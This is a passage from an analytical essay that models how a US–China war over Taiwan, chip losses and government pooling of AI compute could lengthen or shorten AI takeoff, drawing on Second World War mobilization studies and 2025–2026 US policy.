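All the durations in the table assume that the government pools the compute on the day takeoff begins. In practice it would first have to pass orders or laws, negotiate with the companies, secure the sites and make different computer systems work together. Here is the fourfold pool again, with the war and any loss of new chips still beginning at the start of takeoff:

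| Pooling takes effect | Compute keeps growing | Compute growth stops for 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.2 months | 15.5 months |
| After 6 months | 13.0 months | 17.8 months |
| After 12 months | 15.3 months | 19.8 months |
| Never | 18.0 months | 25.1 months |

If the war stops compute growth for a year, takeoff will last longer than it would have in peacetime unless the government organizes the pool within about 6.7 months. Pooling shortens very fast takeoffs the least, because a takeoff that would have lasted six months is over before a government that needs six months to organize the pool can use it.

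The same reasoning limits how far a forecast's early arrival dates can move forward. Suppose wars that lead to mobilization begin at a constant rate λ, and that mobilization takes o years to affect research. A run due after year t can arrive by year t only if such a war began before year t − o. Writing F(t) for the baseline chance of arrival and G(t) for the chance with shocks,

G(t) ≤ F(t) + [1 − F(t)](1 − e^(−λ(t − o))) for t greater than o.

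War can't raise the chance of arrival by any date before mobilization takes effect. If mobilization takes a year, Lifland's August forecast of a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 stays at 10% or less. At the middle rate for a Taiwan war, about 5% a year, his 50% chance by January 2030 could rise to at most 55.7%, even if every such war led to mobilization and mobilization produced an Automated Coder the moment it took effect. The November update forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and a one-year mobilization could affect that forecast only if the war began within about two months of the update.

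A company can change its own research share much faster than a government can merge several companies, so the limit for that channel might be weeks instead of a year. Governments could also start preparing well before a war, so the modeller should count the organizing time from when preparation starts.

### Evidence from the Second World War

American mobilization in the 1940s shows how long the organizing can take. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, calculates that barely 5% of US defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war came before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Mobilization peaked almost two years later, in November 1943. An 18-month takeoff that began on the day of the attack would have ended before that peak.

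The Manhattan Project had a similar timetable. Government-funded uranium research was already under way when the US Army took over the project in the summer of 1942, and the project tested an atomic bomb about three years later, in July 1945. It is the best-known example of a war speeding up research, but any estimate of the years saved is a guess, because nobody knows when a peacetime project would have succeeded. The project also had to build reactors and uranium plants from nothing, whereas an AI project could start with existing data centres. Three years is therefore probably too long for pooling compute, though it may be realistic for building new chip factories.

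In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on every invention funded by the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran one of the largest applied research programmes in American history. They found that its wartime funding helped create technology clusters around the country, with more high-tech businesses and jobs, and that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

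This is good evidence that wartime research money can have large and lasting effects. But the study measures where innovation grew over several decades, not how much sooner particular inventions arrived. Some of the growth in one cluster may also have come from inventors who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. To model takeoff, we need the effect on research speed within a year or two, which the study doesn't estimate.

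The evidence on production is more detailed and more disputed. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) studied monthly records from 61 American aircraft plants, which made 83 models. The government gave more orders to plants it expected to perform well, so a simple comparison of plants would mislead. Ilzetzki therefore used shifts in demand caused by changes in military strategy. When the armed forces wanted more bombers and fewer fighters, demand at a bomber plant rose for reasons unrelated to its efficiency. He measured these shifts by the output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants.

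In the average plant, productivity rose by a third of a percent for each 1% increase in demand. The effect was 60% to 100% larger in plants that were using more of their capacity when the war began. These plants switched from nearly handmade aircraft to production lines, gave more work to subcontractors and reduced absenteeism. If the average relationship held for a doubling of demand, productivity would rise by about 26%, so a plant would need only about 59% more labour and equipment to make twice as many aircraft.

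Field reaches the opposite conclusion for manufacturing as a whole. Total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941, but he calculates that it fell by 1.40% a year from 1941 to 1948. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, gives larger falls during the war, of 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944 and 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945. At 5.1% a year, productivity fell by nearly a fifth in four years.

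Both findings could be right. Productivity can rise every month while a factory makes one model of bomber, fall when the factory retools for another, and then start rising again from a lower level. Field blames sudden changes in what factories had to make, along with shortages, hoarding and interrupted production. He adds that much of what the factories learned was useless once the country stopped making those weapons. *Did War Mobilization Cause Aggregate and Regional Growth?* (Jaworski and Yang, 2024) also finds that the long-run benefit to the country was likely modest at most.

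Field's wartime productivity figures depend on how one compares different weapons. The B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the B-24 on average, but it flew further, carried more and had a computer-based system to aim its guns. If one B-29 was worth three B-24s, the price of bombers hadn't really risen and productivity looks much better. There was no ordinary market for bombers to show whether it was. Field relies mainly on comparing 1941 with 1948, when the economy was largely on a peacetime footing, but he acknowledges that the economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced.

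If the government orders more of the AI chips that factories already make, Ilzetzki's results give some reason to expect productivity gains. If it asks American factories to replace chips made only in Taiwan, the retooling would be closer to what Field describes. The same chips can serve customers or train models, so pooling existing compute avoids much of the disruption that lowered manufacturing productivity in the 1940s.

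The loss of rubber in World War II is a closer precedent for losing Taiwan's chips. According to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, Japan had cut off almost all natural rubber by April 1942, and the United States had effectively no domestic supply. The shortage further lowered productivity and weakened the armed forces. Mobilization didn't protect the country from losing an input that came from a single region, even though many people had foreseen the danger and knew that stockpiles or synthetic rubber could reduce it.

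### What an American AI project could pool

The most detailed estimate for AI is in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI. Berg and Ho consider a US government project that combines private companies' compute and spends a share of national income comparable to the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in 2025, and Apollo cost about twice that share.

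Berg and Ho estimate that by the end of 2027 such a project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. That is about two years ahead of the trend. The run would need roughly 27 million chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 and 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. They think the government could find that much power, partly because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027.

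Most of the chips in this estimate come from pooling rather than new public money. Apollo-level spending of $244 billion a year is close to the $230 billion a year that Berg and Ho already expected American AI hardware to cost. They calculate that pooling alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four to five and put it about a year ahead. In Gan's model, that increase would shorten an 18-month takeoff to 10.3 to 11.2 months, and it is more than the 2.7 times needed to offset a year without compute growth.

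But the estimate dates from July 2025, and the multiple may have fallen since, because pooling adds less as the leading company's share of compute grows. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the two or three largest AI companies would each hold 15–20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027, up from 5–10% when it was written. Taking over every AI chip in the world could in principle multiply a company's compute by 20 if it started with 5% of the total, but only by five if it started with 20%. An American project would gain less than that, because it wouldn't control the chips in China or most other countries.

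Berg and Ho also note that a war over Taiwan might prevent Nvidia from supplying the hardware, although it might also make the government try harder. A much larger training run would also take time to prepare, because it needs smaller tests first, which have to be run one after another. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that larger compute projects take longer to go from the first decision to a finished product. A modeller therefore shouldn't assume that 16 times the compute (two years' worth of growth) would immediately make research four times as fast.

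### American powers and programmes in late 2026

As of November 2026, the United States has several of the tools for mobilization but no programme that pools the companies' compute. On 4 October, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The force will coordinate federal efforts and report within 120 days, by early February 2027, on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. It will not function as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that it will also recommend ways to strengthen the government's response to AI incidents under existing powers. The force adds no compute for now, but it could lead to a larger effort, since Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first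 is high".

The most useful existing legal authority is probably the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president support the production of critical goods with loans and purchase commitments. Berg and Ho suggest using it to give priority to an AI project's power orders. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) describes how a law for wartime mobilization has become a general-purpose tool that presidents of both parties use to subsidize favoured industries. Sofi (2026) reports in *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* that Trump issued two determinations under the act in April 2026, covering the electricity grid and large-scale energy infrastructure.

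The act's use in October 2026 shows why such powers work slowly. Trump invoked it to support oil production and refining after the war with Iran had driven up fuel prices. According to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, he wrote in his memo that long lead times, permits and supply chains were to blame for the lack of capacity. In CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, the energy adviser Tom Kloza said that American refineries had no spare capacity and that bringing units back into service takes months or quarters. Chip production would take even longer to expand, because chip factories can take years to build.

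The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), a July executive order, aimed to speed up federal approval. But LB.ua's *Дональд Трамп пригрозив запровадити величезний податок для компаній* (2026), a Ukrainian report citing the Financial Times, says that New York State has since introduced a one-year moratorium on new data centres. Sixteen other states are considering similar bans, and at least 100 municipalities have adopted their own. Trump has threatened a "huge tax" on companies that build data centres abroad. In wartime the federal government might try to override local bans, but until it did, faster federal permits would help only where states and towns allowed construction.

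Emergency powers can also take electricity away from AI. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, describes an October order that authorises moving large electricity users to back-up power if needed. If a war damaged the grid or fuel supplies, the government would have to choose between powering AI research, weapons factories and homes. A simulation shouldn't assume the government would always choose AI.

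### Would a war over Taiwan speed AI up?

Most published guesses are that a war or crisis would not speed takeoff up. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would almost certainly slow AI by disrupting access to compute. The post also considers what would happen if American or Chinese leaders decided during the fighting that advanced AI was decisive. In that case, it predicts secret national projects and little room for safety research, but also attacks on chip factories and data centres. If the two countries sabotaged each other heavily enough, AGI could arrive much later.

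In the discussion of the 2043 essay, a critic asked how likely an invasion was to raise the odds of transformative AGI by that year. One co-author guessed maybe 20%, higher if the war started by about 2030 and near zero if it started in 2041. That pattern makes sense if mobilization takes years to organize and produce results, because a war in 2041 would leave almost no time before 2043. The 20% is close to the 18% chance that Manifold's traders gave to a war shortening AI timelines, though neither figure comes from a model.

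In Gan's model, a fourfold pool easily beats the break-even point when war comes at the start of takeoff. But pooling is a one-off gain worth about a year of compute growth, whereas a long chip shortage leaves the project increasingly far behind the normal trend. The further away the milestone is, the more of the missing growth the project would have used.

Suppose a war begins five years before the Automated Coder is due and stops compute growth for three years. If Gan's equation holds that far back, even a project that pools four times the compute reaches the Automated Coder 22 months late, and takeoff then lasts 19.2 months. Fully offsetting the shortage would require pooling about 37 times the compute, which isn't feasible. If the same war began at the start of takeoff, the project with four times the compute would finish takeoff in 15.8 months, more than two months sooner than in peacetime.

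The 20% guess comes from a discussion in which transformative AGI seemed far off, so it may be too low for a war that begins during takeoff. But the model assumes that the government wants to speed up AI, organizes quickly and keeps its data centres safe, and in many wars at least one of those assumptions would be false. About 20% still seems a reasonable starting point for wars well before takeoff, with a somewhat higher figure for wars during it.

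As with long delays, the modeller shouldn't apply the average effect to every run. In a simple example, every war begins at the start of takeoff and stops compute growth for a year, and one in five also immediately quadruples the pool. Takeoff lasts 15.5 months in those runs and 25.1 months in the rest. The average of 23.2 months doesn't show that some wars shorten takeoff.

A better method is to draw the causes separately for each war: whether the government mobilizes, how much compute it pools, how long it takes to organize, and how long new chips stop arriving. Pooling could plausibly multiply compute by two to five, and organizing could take three months to two years, but both ranges are guesses. The equations then determine whether that war delays TED-AI or brings it forward. If far more than a fifth of the wars before takeoff bring it forward, the modeller should first check whether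 the simulated governments organize too quickly.
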